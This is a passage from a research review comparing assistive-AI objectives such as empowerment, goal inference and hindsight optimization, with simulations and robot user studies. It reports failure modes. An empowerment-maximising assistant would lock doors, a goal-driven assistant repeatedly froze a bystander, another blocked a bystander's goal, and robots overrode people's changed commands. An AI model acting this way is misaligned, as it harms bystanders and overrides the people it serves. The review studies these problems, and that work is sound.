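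This inference holds only if the person keeps pursuing their goal. Realised influence is the sum of goal revelation and any influence that the goal does not explain, such as the effects of idle or random actions. Suppose the person sometimes flips a switch at random in either mode and otherwise tries the door they want. When about 12 per cent of their actions are switch flips, both modes score 2.6 bits. If they flip switches more often, the switch mode scores higher. Someone who finds every door locked might well start playing with the switches, and an assistant that learned from recordings of this would have a reason to keep the doors locked.

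### An interface with its wires crossed

Maximising goal revelation would avoid the switch board, since the board reveals nothing about which room the person wants. But it fails in another way. Suppose a person has two buttons, each for a different room. Each button takes them to its room 90 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves them where they are. The path reveals 0.9 bits about their goal, while the minimum implied by the 90 per cent success rate is 0.53 bits.

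Now suppose somebody crosses the wires, so that each button leads to the other room. An observer who knows this can still work out which room the person wanted, so the path still reveals 0.9 bits about the goal. But the person never reaches that room, and the floor falls to zero. An assistant that maximises goal revelation has no reason to prefer the working buttons to the crossed ones.

Crossed wires do not change empowerment either, because the person can still reach every outcome by pressing the right button. Empowerment is a fair measure here if the person can learn the new layout. The proof assumes that the person keeps pressing the same button for the same goal, but people with two buttons would soon stop doing that. Crossed wires would be much harder to cope with on an arm that a person steers through several control modes.

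Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite earlier researchers on learned interfaces who noticed the same problem with randomly rearranged keys. Those researchers added a reward for commands that depend clearly on the situation, assuming that people press keys more erratically when an interface makes no sense to them. Measuring attainment directly does not require that assumption.

### How often the measures agree

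The switch board and the crossed wires are deliberately extreme. To test less contrived settings, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used the 50,000 random situations in which they also measured ambiguity and aliasing, 50 in each of 1,000 environments. Within each environment, they compared the situations that scored highest on each measure.

Selecting by empowerment and by goal revelation gave the same situation in 57.8 per cent of environments, and selecting by goal revelation and by the floor from attainment did so in 41.8 per cent. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, but with 50 situations to choose from, two unrelated measures would agree only 2 per cent of the time.

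The disagreements were also mostly small. On average, the situation with the highest floor ranked above 96 per cent of the others for goal revelation. Empowerment and the floor, the farthest apart in the chain, had a rank correlation of 0.58, so they put about 79 per cent of pairs of situations in the same order.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the test favours agreement. Every outcome is a possible goal, so there are no useless switches, and there are no crossed wires. Even so, agreement fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew. Each situation involves a single choice, so the test can't show how the differences would build up over a longer task.

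### Hindsight optimization without any idea of the goal

Hindsight optimization avoids the switch board because it works with costs and a list of goals. But an assistant that has no idea of the goal could also use it, by treating every state as an equally likely goal. Under Javdani and colleagues' rule, the assistant then picks the action with the lowest cost-to-go averaged over all states.

Minimising the average cost-to-go differs from maximising empowerment because it still takes the length of the walk into account when every cell is within the horizon. On an empty five-by-five grid, the average walk to a cell is 4 steps from a corner and 2.4 from the centre, so a robot that minimised the average cost-to-go would put the person down in the centre. A robot that maximised empowerment over eight steps would rate every starting cell equally, because the person could reach the whole grid from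 any of them.

The average cost-to-go is infinite if it includes any place the person cannot reach. The designer has to replace the infinite values with a finite penalty, and the size of that penalty determines how much opening up another room is worth compared with shortening a walk.

Cost-to-go doesn't solve the problem of the switches either. The hall, the four rooms and the 128 positions of the board make 640 states. Suppose all of them are possible goals and the robot has to choose one mode for all three steps. The person can reach 64 of the states in the switch mode and 5 in the door mode. If the penalty for an unreachable state is more than three steps, the switch mode has the lower average cost, and the robot locks the doors. If only the four rooms were on its list of goals, the robot would open the doors, so hindsight optimization gets this case right because somebody gave it a good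 list.

An assistant that infers the person's goal can also recover from a bad list of goals by watching the person. Suppose they try the door of the second room, and the user model assumes people only try the doors of rooms they want. That leaves 128 states, all in the second room. The person can reach none of them in the switch mode, but in the door mode they can reach the one with the switches as they are, so the robot now opens the doors. An assistant that maximises empowerment would still prefer the switches, because it does not use the person's actions as evidence in this way.

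### Individual power: a goal set without a belief

An assistant could also keep a goal set without ever estimating which of the goals the person has. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose this and call the quantity they measure individual power:

I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ,

summed over the goals g in the goal set. C_g is the probability that the person would attain g if they tried, with a discount for each step it takes. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2.

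To compute C_g, the robot needs a model of how a person with each goal would act, much like the user model in goal inference. The robot never applies Bayes' rule to this model, so each goal's weight stays the same whatever the person does.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from properties they think a measure of power should have. The exponent makes reliable options count for more. Two goals that the person is sure to attain give 1 bit, while four goals, each with a 50% chance of success, give zero, because 4 × (½)² = 1. The unreliable wheelchair gives 0.17 bits, and the repaired one gives 1 bit.

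If the goals are the four rooms, the door mode scores 2 bits and the person can attain none of the goals in the switch mode, so a robot that maximises individual power opens the doors. It also prefers working buttons to buttons with crossed wires, because crossed wires make every C_g zero.

But all this depends on the goal set. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the measure, for instance because some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest making every state a goal, which removes the designer's choice. On the switch board, however, making every state a goal brings the problem back. Without the discount, the person can attain 64 goals in the switch mode and 5 in the door mode, or 6 bits against 2.32, the same as empowerment measured on final states.

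Individual power has another advantage over empowerment because it allows for human error. Suppose a person faces k options that each lead to a different goal, and picks the right one with a probability that follows the exponential user model with β = 2. With two options, their individual power is 0.63 bits. It peaks at 1.09 bits with six options. With 100 options it is −1.05 bits, lower than with only one option, because the person would pick the right option just 7 per cent of the time. Empowerment would be 6.64 bits with 100 options and would keep rising as more were added.

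For the same reason, the robot sometimes asks for confirmation. In one example, a person gives a wrong command 10 per cent of the time and loses 1 per cent of a goal's value with each step of delay. Asking once before acting raises the person's score for each goal from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly. A robot that uses hindsight optimization has no such reason to ask.

The robot can also increase the person's power by committing in advance to how it will respond. In the example of the plate with eight bites of food, moving the fork nearer to all of them helps a little, but the robot could instead offer eight labelled buttons and promise to fetch whichever bite the person chooses. If the person always presses the right button, each C_g is close to 1, and their individual power is close to 3 bits. The robot can then feed someone without guessing what they want, as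 long as they can press eight different buttons.

There is still little evidence that a robot can learn to act on such a measure. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) reports a test of an earlier version of the measure in a small simulated grid, where a locked door kept a person from their goal. Every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

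Heitzig and Potham also describe how to combine individual power with goal inference by weighting each goal by the robot's current belief in it. With equal weights, the robot behaves as described above. When one goal has all the weight, the robot raises the person's chance of attaining that goal. The weighted sum resembles the one in hindsight optimization, but it adds up chances of success instead of costs, and the robot can adjust how fast it learns and forgets what the person seems to want.

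### Goals that use up options

Some people want things that will leave them with fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will then have far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage them for that reason.

The problem also arises in something as small as a meal. A person with eight pieces of food on their plate has 3 bits of choice about what to eat next, and after eating one they have 2.81. If the assistant's only objective is to keep those options open, it does best when the person never eats. The copilot that hovered in the moon-landing game made a similar mistake, because landing would have ended the player's control over the craft.

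Myers and colleagues' theorem does not cover such cases, because its proof assumes that the effects of every action wear off, and the effects of having a child do not.

Individual power reduces the problem but does not remove it. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to delay irreversible actions but eventually obey, because a person does not have a choice if the robot never carries it out. They also expect it to give people the means to harm themselves only if it thinks they will most probably not do so. The same trade-off would apply to any option that rules out others, however much the person wants it, so the robot would be most willing to offer such an option to the people it thinks least likely to take it.

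Weighting each goal by its estimated probability would help. If the robot were almost sure that a family wanted a child, the holidays they lost by having one would count for little. But the robot would then have to infer the family's goals, and this works only if having a child is among the goals it considers.

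## Simulated comparisons of the two approaches

The proofs about empowerment cover either averages over every possible reward or deliberately extreme cases. Simulations give a rough idea of how often each approach fails on a simple task and how many extra steps the help adds when it works. In nearly all the tests below, a program simulates the person, so the tests leave out most of what real people do when an assistant gets in their way.

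### A person shut in by blocks

Du and colleagues compared the two approaches on their grid of heavy blocks. In one condition, the simulated person started in a corner, shut in by two blocks. In the other, they started in the centre with a block on each of the four sides. The person always moved greedily towards a goal cell that the robot could not see. Each condition had 100 trials with randomly chosen goals, and a trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

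The robot that inferred goals had one of three sets of candidate goals: the true goal and one other cell, two cells that were not the true goal, or every cell on the grid. The robot that raised empowerment had no goal set. It was run with two estimates of empowerment, one from counting end states and one from the variance proxy. For comparison, another robot knew the goal from the start.

| Robot | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps |
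|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal, two candidates, true goal listed | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises empowerment, by counting | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
| Raises empowerment, by variance proxy | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |

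Goal inference is the better method when its list of possible goals is short and correct. It never failed, and a person starting from the centre needed 2.57 steps on average, against 4.8 with the empowerment robot, which has to clear a way out without knowing which way the person wants to go.

With a wrong or very long list of possible goals, goal inference from the centre worked only about half the time. The difference between 55 and 50 per cent could easily be chance in 100 trials, so listing every cell was not clearly better than listing two wrong ones. The same lists reduced success much less in the corner, perhaps because the robot had only two blocks to misplace there.

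The variance proxy succeeded almost as often, but the person had to walk further, 8.79 steps from the corner compared with 5.24. Its one failure, like those of goal inference, happened because a block was on the goal.

### How the robot gets stuck

The inferring robot failed when it put a block on the true goal and the person, waiting beside it, gave the robot no further evidence.

This loop depends as much on the robot's user model as on goal inference in general. Standing still beside a block is informative, because someone who wanted another reachable cell would keep walking. If the user model allowed for blocked goals, the robot would soon put most of the probability on the cell under the block and have a reason to move the block. This works only if the true goal is among the candidates, so it could help the robot that considers every cell but not the one with two wrong candidates. A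 real person would probably also point at the block or complain.

Du and colleagues suggest switching to empowerment instead when inference stalls, but leave this hybrid to future work. The person is next to a block, so moving it away opens another cell to them, and that cell is the goal.

The task also suits empowerment, which rises fastest when a trapped person gets some room to move. Du and colleagues simulated various starting positions and highlighted the two in which the person is trapped.

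### Counting the failures

The step counts in the table are averages over successful trials only, which makes goal inference look better than it was. From the centre, the robot that considered every cell as a possible goal averaged 2.27 steps, while the robot that considered only two, one of them correct, averaged 2.57. The first robot can't have been the better helper, because it failed in half its trials. It probably failed on the harder goals, so its average covers an easier set.

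Counting each failure as the full 1,000 steps would raise the goal-inference robot's average to about 501, but that figure mostly reflects the step limit Du and colleagues chose. A fairer comparison is to ask how many steps a failure must count as before the empowerment robot has the lower average. From the centre, the threshold is 8 steps, whether the goal set was too long or lacked the true goal. From the corner, it is 14 steps. Never arriving is surely worse than that, so the empowerment robot's slower help is worth accepting whenever the goal set is unreliable. When the goal set is short and correct, the person gets slower help with no benefit in return.

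### More blocks

Myers and colleagues made the same task harder. They treated the two-block version as the original and added versions with five, seven and ten blocks. On a five-by-five grid, ten blocks and the person leave only 14 cells free.

They compared their own method, ESR, with AvE, a random helper and two methods based on inference. One was Du and colleagues' goal inference, which had a model of how the grid works. The other inferred a reward function from the person's behaviour. With two blocks, ESR and AvE did equally well in the end, although ESR took longer to learn. On the harder grids, ESR did much better than all the others, and AvE did worse than the random helper. Leaving the assistant's own action out of ESR's networks made learning much harder, especially with many blocks, probably because the networks then had to treat the assistant's moves as noise.

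Myers and colleagues attribute AvE's collapse to complexity, but a grid with 14 free cells should not be hard to explore by sampling. The way they estimated empowerment may matter more. They describe AvE as measuring the variance of simulated end states, which is an unreliable proxy where blocks break up the space. If their version did use variance, the result is evidence against that proxy, but it does not show how well an assistant that counted end states would have done.

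### Three kitchens

Myers and colleagues also used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program that had learned to imitate recorded players took the person's role. It fetched and cooked ingredients, while the assistant moved ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. In the cramped room layout, the two have to pass things through a narrow space, and in the coordination ring layout, around a ring-shaped kitchen.

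| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR scores highest in every kitchen. Reward inference scores below the random helper in two of the three kitchens, and AvE scores below it in all three. The differences are negligible in the coordination ring but very large in the cramped room, where a team with AvE scores about a thirteenth as much as a team with the random helper.

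A trained assistant that does worse than a random one is getting in the person's way, perhaps by standing where they need to walk. These baselines are too weak to show that inferring what people want is a bad approach, or that ESR is eighteen times as good as an earlier empowerment method. The random assistant is a more useful comparison. ESR improves on it modestly, by 21 per cent in the first kitchen, 40 per cent in the second and 32 per cent in the third.

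The kitchen games also give the assistant no hidden goal to infer, because the person always wants to cook and serve dishes. The games test coordination. In one example from the coordination ring, the assistant waits until the person puts an onion in an empty pot and then adds one itself, although another pot is nearly full. Adding to the fuller pot might well have produced a dish sooner, but following the person's lead gives their action more effect on what happens next, which is what ESR rewards.

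A later test of effective empowerment used programming tasks instead of kitchens. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports that assistants trained in this way raised a simulated programmer's success rate on difficult coding questions by an average of 192 per cent, nearly tripling it, compared with assistants trained by supervised fine-tuning, that is, by imitating examples. The fine-tuned assistants do not maintain an estimate of what the programmer wants, so this test does not compare empowerment with goal inference either.

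### Planning for 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses

The empowerment studies all treat a large number of possible goals as a reason to abandon inference. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) instead scales inference up to a Minecraft building game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Earlier work on this kind of problem had used fewer than 20.

The game takes place on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. Both players can move, place blocks and break them. The pair gains a point for each correct change to the house and loses a point for each incorrect one. Only the person can see the plan of the house.

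Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it failed. Early in training most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned that building loses points and did almost nothing. The best of many variations, which rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, built 7 per cent of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the person from building in order to place the blocks itself.

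AssistanceZero separates predicting the house from deciding what to do. A neural network reads the history of the game so far and produces four things:

- for every cell, the probability of each block type in the finished house
- a prediction of the person's next action
- a suggestion for the assistant's next action
- an estimate of the points still to come.

A tree search then plays out possible continuations, as AlphaZero does for chess and Go. AlphaZero is given the rules and the scoring, but here the person's moves and the points both depend on a plan the assistant can't see, so the network has to predict them. In each continuation, the search samples an action for the person and scores the assistant's action by its average points under the predicted house. It then passes the longer history back to the network, which may now predict a different house.

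In this search, unlike in hindsight optimization, the person's simulated actions gradually reveal the goal, so waiting to see what the person does can be the best move. After training, the assistant did equally well without the search, so the network had learned whatever the search added.

| Helper | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
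| Best PPO assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

These figures come from tests on houses that the assistant had not trained on, with a simulated person who had learned by imitation. A version of AssistanceZero with no memory of earlier moves contributed nothing, which is good evidence that AssistanceZero helped by inferring the plan and not by following habits that suit every house.

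### A better model of the builder

An assistant that trains with a simulated person learns to help that person, so the simulation has to resemble real people. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight simulated people and compared them with recordings of five volunteers in 18 building sessions.

Two of the eight models tried to earn as many points as possible, with some randomness, much like the user models in the robot-arm studies. They predicted real actions badly and built far too fast, finishing about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. Three others only imitated the recordings. They predicted people's actions well but built too slowly because small errors added up. The last three combined imitation with planning. They predicted actions nearly as well, and the best of them built at close to the human pace. It finished 26 per cent of the house in three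 minutes and 91 per cent in twenty, by which time people had finished 95 per cent.

Assistants that trained with the two point-maximising models did worst when paired with the other simulated people. This is another instance of the user-model problem, which a fairly small set of recordings reduced in this case.

With the best simulated person, AssistanceZero cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant to continue the person's building the way an autocomplete tool continues code, and then fine-tuned it to copy an expert human helper. This assistant saved no more than about five actions, either before or after fine-tuning.

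They then tested the assistant on 16 people. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, against 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For instance, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would break the others.

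### What made so many goals manageable

Assistance games are still hard to solve in general. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that works with an informed person over many rounds and sees only what the person does. It gives efficient algorithms that approach 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the value the pair could achieve with the best joint strategy, and proves that guaranteeing a better fraction is computationally intractable. AssistanceZero has no such guarantee, and it works because the building game has features that a worst case lacks.

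Most importantly, the assistant's belief breaks up into small pieces. The assistant stores ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells, or 11,000 numbers in all, rather than a list of possible houses. The score also breaks up, since each block is right or wrong on its own. If the assistant thinks a block belongs in a cell with probability p, placing it there earns 2p − 1 points on average. At 70 per cent that is a gain of 0.4, and at 40 per cent a loss of 0.2. So the assistant can do useful work on the parts of the house it is fairly sure about while it has no idea about the rest.

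Storing a separate probability for each cell loses information about how the cells depend on each other. If the walls are equally likely to be four or five blocks high, every cell in the fifth row has a probability of one half, and those numbers don't record that the row is either complete or entirely missing. The network makes up for this by predicting again after every move. Once the person places one block in the fifth row, the probabilities for the rest of the row can rise, because the training houses had level walls.

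This relies on the houses being alike. All the plans, including those for the test houses, which were new to the assistant, come from one collection that volunteers built. Laidlaw and colleagues assigned a house to each participant, so nobody asked the assistant to help with a bridge or a statue. The experiment is therefore a much better answer to the objection that there are too many goals than to the objection that the true goal may be missing from the list.

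Mistakes also do little harm in this game. A wrong block loses a point, and the person can remove it with one action, which also lets the assistant learn that it was wrong. On the grid of Du and colleagues, a wrong move could leave the person with no chance of success. *MindZero* (2026) describes a test in which mistakes are intermediate in severity. A helper watches someone trying to put together two blocks of particular colours and has to come up with its own hypotheses about which two. If it commits too early and has to revise its guess, the penalty can be large, and if it waits too long, there is little left to help with.

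Laidlaw and colleagues did not test an assistant that raises empowerment, and it is unclear what one would do in their game, because the person has unlimited blocks and can already build any house. Finishing a wall for them saves a lot of work but adds almost nothing to what they could do. The blocks grid and the building game each suit the method of the group that designed it, and neither group tried the other's task.

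### What happens to a bystander

All the comparisons so far involve one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* adds a bystander whom the assistant isn't trying to help. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to their own goals on a five-by-five grid, while the assistant moves boxes. The assistant is trained either to raise the user's empowerment or to get the user to their goal. The study calls the second objective goal inference, but according to its appendix, this assistant observes the user's goal. The results therefore compare the assistant's objectives without any effect from inference errors.

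The study estimates a person's empowerment as the information that one randomly chosen move carries about where they will be three steps later, if everyone moves at random after that first move. A layout counts as disempowering if the bystander has less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random. The study used 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant.

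| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that raises the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, while one that works towards the user's goal did so in up to 96 per cent. The difference between the two objectives was not significant when the assistant had to be next to a box to move it, but it was large when the assistant could act from anywhere.

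The starkest result came from the freezing condition, in which the assistant could hold the bystander still for three steps. The assistant working towards the user's goal did this repeatedly, whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. The study suggests that, for this assistant, the bystander's movements are only interference. An assistant that raises empowerment calculates the user's options on the assumption that the bystander moves at random, so it has already allowed for those movements and gains less by stopping them.

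The 27 per cent rate may be low partly because the reference is a random assistant. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes freeze the bystander too, so a trained assistant can more easily look harmless by comparison. This doesn't affect the gap between the two objectives, since both are compared with the same reference.

Raising empowerment can still cause harm that working towards a goal does not. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. This happened only when it was raising the user's empowerment, because an assistant working towards a goal has a reason to go elsewhere. In another layout, the bystander starts behind a box in a corner, and the assistant never moves the box. The user's goal never appears in that corner, so the assistant that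 works towards the goal has no reason to open it. The one that raises empowerment has a slight reason to, because the corner is one more place where the user could go.

A theorem in the study ties the harm to the assistant's choices. Some actions help the user at the bystander's expense. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant picks them than the random one does, let δ be the least that each costs the bystander, and let ε be the most that the bystander can gain from everything else the assistant does differently. The bystander ends up worse off whenever

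ηδ > ε.

If the assistant takes three more such actions in a run, each reducing the bystander's total empowerment over the run by at least half a bit, and restores at most one bit elsewhere, the bystander loses at least half a bit overall. This is little more than arithmetic, and ε would be hard to know in advance, but it explains how the same layout can be harmless with one objective and harmful with the other.

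In the study's 110 layouts where a person has to fetch a key before entering the goal, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106. The obvious remedy is for the assistant to raise the sum of both people's empowerment. With this joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also reached their goal more often, and the user less often. The sum weights both people equally, which is only one possible choice, and with several bystanders the assistant would have to know what actions are open to each of them.

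## User studies of robots that infer goals

Unlike the simulated people in these comparisons, real people have opinions about the help they get, and the robot that gets them to their goal fastest is often not the one they like best. The main evidence comes from three studies in which Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimization with methods that settle on a single goal before helping. Participants grasped objects, speared food with a fork and wrapped gifts beside a robot.

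### Grasping objects

Ten people steered a robot arm with two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. All had worked with robots, though not with this system. Each person picked up every object once with hindsight optimization and once with predict-then-blend, and the order of the methods varied between people. Predict-then-blend based its confidence on distance, so it gave no help at the start of a reach.

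Users finished significantly faster with hindsight optimization than with blending (p = 0.006, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6 times in 1,000 if the methods were equally fast), and they moved the joystick less (p = 0.021). The gains were largest in the trials that took longest with blending, but part of that pattern is to be expected, because a trial that was slow through bad luck has the most room for improvement.

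Participants noticed that they were faster with hindsight optimization but felt less in control (p = 0.007). They rated how much they would like to use each system, giving blending 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimization 4.1. Asked to choose between the two on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), they averaged 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant, and ten people are too few to establish which system people prefer. Javdani and colleagues called the result surprising when they first published it in 2015, because earlier studies had found that people prefer faster help even when it gives them less control.

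The joystick recordings suggest why opinions differed. One participant who preferred hindsight optimization left most of the movement to the arm. This person gave no input along one of the three axes in any trial, because the help in that direction brought the hand closer to all three objects.

People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. For one of them, Javdani and colleagues computed what the robot would have done if it had known the goal. The person's input sometimes opposed that movement too, so a better guess about the goal would not have removed the conflict. The robot's cost function depended only on distance to a grasp, and this person apparently wanted to get there in another way. This person still finished sooner with hindsight optimization than with blending. Another participant also found hindsight optimization faster after some practice, but said, "I still don't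 like feeling it has a mind of its own".

### Spearing food

The feeding study used a harder task and a Kinova Mico, a commercial arm for people with disabilities. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people aged 19 to 59 and analysed the results of 22, because one had not understood the instructions. A plate held three bites of food. The participant said which bite they wanted, so that the experimenters could check the result, then steered a fork until it was directly above that bite. When they held down a button, the arm speared the bite and served it.

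The joystick had only two axes, so people had to switch between three control modes to move and turn the fork. Everyone did five trials with each of four methods: direct teleoperation, predict-then-blend, hindsight optimization and full autonomy, in which the robot picked a bite itself. The table compares hindsight optimization with the other three, counting only statistically significant differences.

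| Measure | Against direct teleoperation | Against predict-then-blend | Against full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Higher | Higher | No difference |
| Time | Faster | Faster | Slower |
| Mode switches | Fewer | Fewer | No difference |
| Joystick movement | Less | Less | More |
| Feeling of control | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Feeling of speed | Higher | Higher | No difference |
| Liking and ranking | No difference | Higher | No difference |

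Hindsight optimization had a borderline advantage over blending in success rate (p = 0.0498) and a clear advantage in time (p < 0.001). Blending was no better than direct teleoperation in success, time or mode switches. It provided assistance only 31 per cent of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold, while the whole task took 18.5 seconds on average with hindsight optimization.

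Blending did so badly in the feeding study because the hard part of the task came first. People had to switch modes to turn the fork downwards before they could move it towards a bite, and until they moved it, the predictor had little evidence about which bite they wanted. In the grasping study, people first moved the hand towards an object, which was easy, and by the time the hand had to turn, the predictor was confident enough to help. One participant in the feeding study said of blending that "most of the hard work was done by me".

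All three bites needed the fork to point downwards, so hindsight optimization could turn it without knowing which one the person wanted. Many people gave little input until the robot had turned the fork and brought it near the food, then steered towards their bite. Eight of the 22 participants never switched modes with hindsight optimization. But a fixed routine that turned the fork at the start of every trial might have given much of the same benefit without any inference. Javdani and colleagues did not test one, so their result is stronger evidence for helping early than for keeping a probability distribution over goals.

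Full autonomy was the fastest method, but its task was easier because it didn't have to find out what the person wanted. If it chose at random among three bites, it would pick the right one a third of the time. One participant complained that it ignored "the marshmallow I wanted", and another said it made them feel inadequate. On average, people ranked direct teleoperation above both full autonomy and blending, though not significantly.

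Hindsight optimization had a slightly higher average success rate than full autonomy, perhaps because people could correct small errors in where the camera had located the food. These corrections took effort because the arm kept moving the fork back to the wrong spot. Better goal inference would not prevent such errors, since the robot can correctly infer which piece of food a person wants and still have the wrong location for it.

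### Wrapping gifts beside a robot

In the third study, the person and the robot did separate jobs instead of sharing control of one machine. Four boxes stood on a table between them. The person tied a ribbon around each box, and the robot, called HERB, stamped each one with a marker. They could work in any order, but they got in each other's way if they chose the same box. Javdani and colleagues recruited 28 people and analysed data from 26 of them, or 21 for measurements that depended on a motion-tracking camera.

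The robot using hindsight optimization kept updating its belief about the person's goal and changed course when the person did. A predict-then-act robot waited until one box had a 50 per cent probability of being the person's goal, chose a different box to stamp, and then ignored the person until it had finished. A third robot stamped the boxes in a fixed random order. Javdani and colleagues counted a collision whenever the robot's hand came within 8 centimetres of the person's.

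| Robot's method | Trials with a collision | Robot's working time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 12 of 26 | 46.4 s | 58.6 s |
| Predict-then-act | 8 of 26 | 56.7 s | 60.6 s |
| Hindsight optimization | 0 of 26 | 64.6 s | 65.9 s |

Hindsight optimization avoided every collision, but the whole task took significantly longer with it than with either of the other two methods. The robot was slower because it constantly replanned its movements, while the other methods used a planner that optimised each movement in advance. The people usually finished before the robot, so the robot's speed determined the total time.

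The person benefited, but only slightly. They spent 0.46 seconds waiting for the robot, compared with 1.62 seconds with the fixed order. The predict-then-act robot was in collision for 0.44 per cent of the time, or about a quarter of a second per trial. People rated trials with a collision lower, but once Javdani and colleagues accounted for collisions, the method made no significant difference to the ratings.

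### People who switch goals or hesitate

In all three studies, the robot considered three or four possible goals, which always included the true one. In the two joystick studies, the person chose one goal at the start of each trial and kept it. Newer studies mostly keep the list of goals short. For instance, Genua and colleagues asked participants to pick three items from a container in a set order. However, some newer studies no longer assume that the goal stays the same.

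In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used a robot arm to grasp one of three pieces of stationery. In some trials they kept to one object. In others they switched to another on the way, or went back and forth, for example from B to A and back to B. They switched when they heard a sound, so their changes of goal were not spontaneous.

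The ordinary form of assistance in this study added up the movements towards all three objects, weighted by their probabilities, and blended the result with the person's command. It shortened the task compared with no assistance. But it did not notably reduce disagreement, which Chen and colleagues measured as the average difference in direction between the person's and the robot's commands. When people went back and forth, disagreement was higher with assistance than without it.

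Chen and colleagues' method varies how the arm responds with the robot's confidence. While the robot is unsure of the goal, the arm resists movement least in the direction the robot favours. Once the robot is confident, the arm pulls in that direction. People finished faster and disagreed with the robot less than with ordinary assistance, and 10 of the 12 preferred the method. The lower disagreement could mean that the robot inferred people's goals better, or that people gave way to it. Participants did say that they adjusted their movements to its cues.

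A robot that pulls towards a goal the person has just abandoned can also make them fail. Song and colleagues tested this with a monkey that steered a virtual robot through electrodes implanted in its brain. The robot's controller was given five possible targets, and the true target jumped to another of the five when the robot was about halfway there. Over 1,786 trials, the monkey succeeded 79.7 per cent of the time without assistance and 67.4 per cent with it.

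Assistance from the same controller had raised the same monkey's success rate from 57.1 to 79.4 per cent in a task where an obstacle appeared on the way and the target did not move. When the target jumped, the monkey did well if it turned quickly, but if it turned late, the controller had already assigned a high probability to the old target and overrode the new commands.

### Passing one goal on the way to another

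Song and colleagues also compared their controller with hindsight optimization in a study of 26 people with no experience of the task. Participants used four arrow keys to drive a simulated robot around obstacles to a marked target. The other possible goals were distractors, which the robot could drive through. Because hindsight optimization has no built-in way to avoid obstacles, the researchers added a force that pushed the robot away from them.

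| Method | Reached the goal | Hit an obstacle | Ran out of inputs | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 94.6% | 5.4% | 0% | 6 people |
| Hindsight optimization with obstacle avoidance | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0% | 1 person |
| Song and colleagues' controller | 97.3% | 0% | 2.7% | 19 people |

Participants called hindsight optimization "too aggressive", and some paused to work out what it was doing. They felt much less safe with it than with direct control, although they hit obstacles about equally often with both. When a distractor lay near the true goal, the assistance sometimes pulled the robot towards the distractor. When the way to the goal led through a distractor, the assistance could hold the robot there, and the robot swung back and forth as the person tried to steer it away.

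The robot probably got stuck because Javdani and colleagues' cost function assigns lower values to steps near a target, so the inferred probability that a person wants a target rises the longer they stay near it. This inference is reasonable for a hand that slows down to grasp a cup, but not for a robot passing one door on the way to another. In the earlier studies, the goals were on plates and tables, and people rarely had a reason to pass through one goal to reach another.

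The added force caused trouble, so the comparison isn't a clean test of hindsight optimization. In narrow passages the force made the robot bounce, and people overcorrected. Song and colleagues' controller failed in a similar way in a few trials. It had learned from paths generated by a planning program, not by people, and it sometimes stopped a person from going round an obstacle on the side they preferred.

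### Speed against the sense of control

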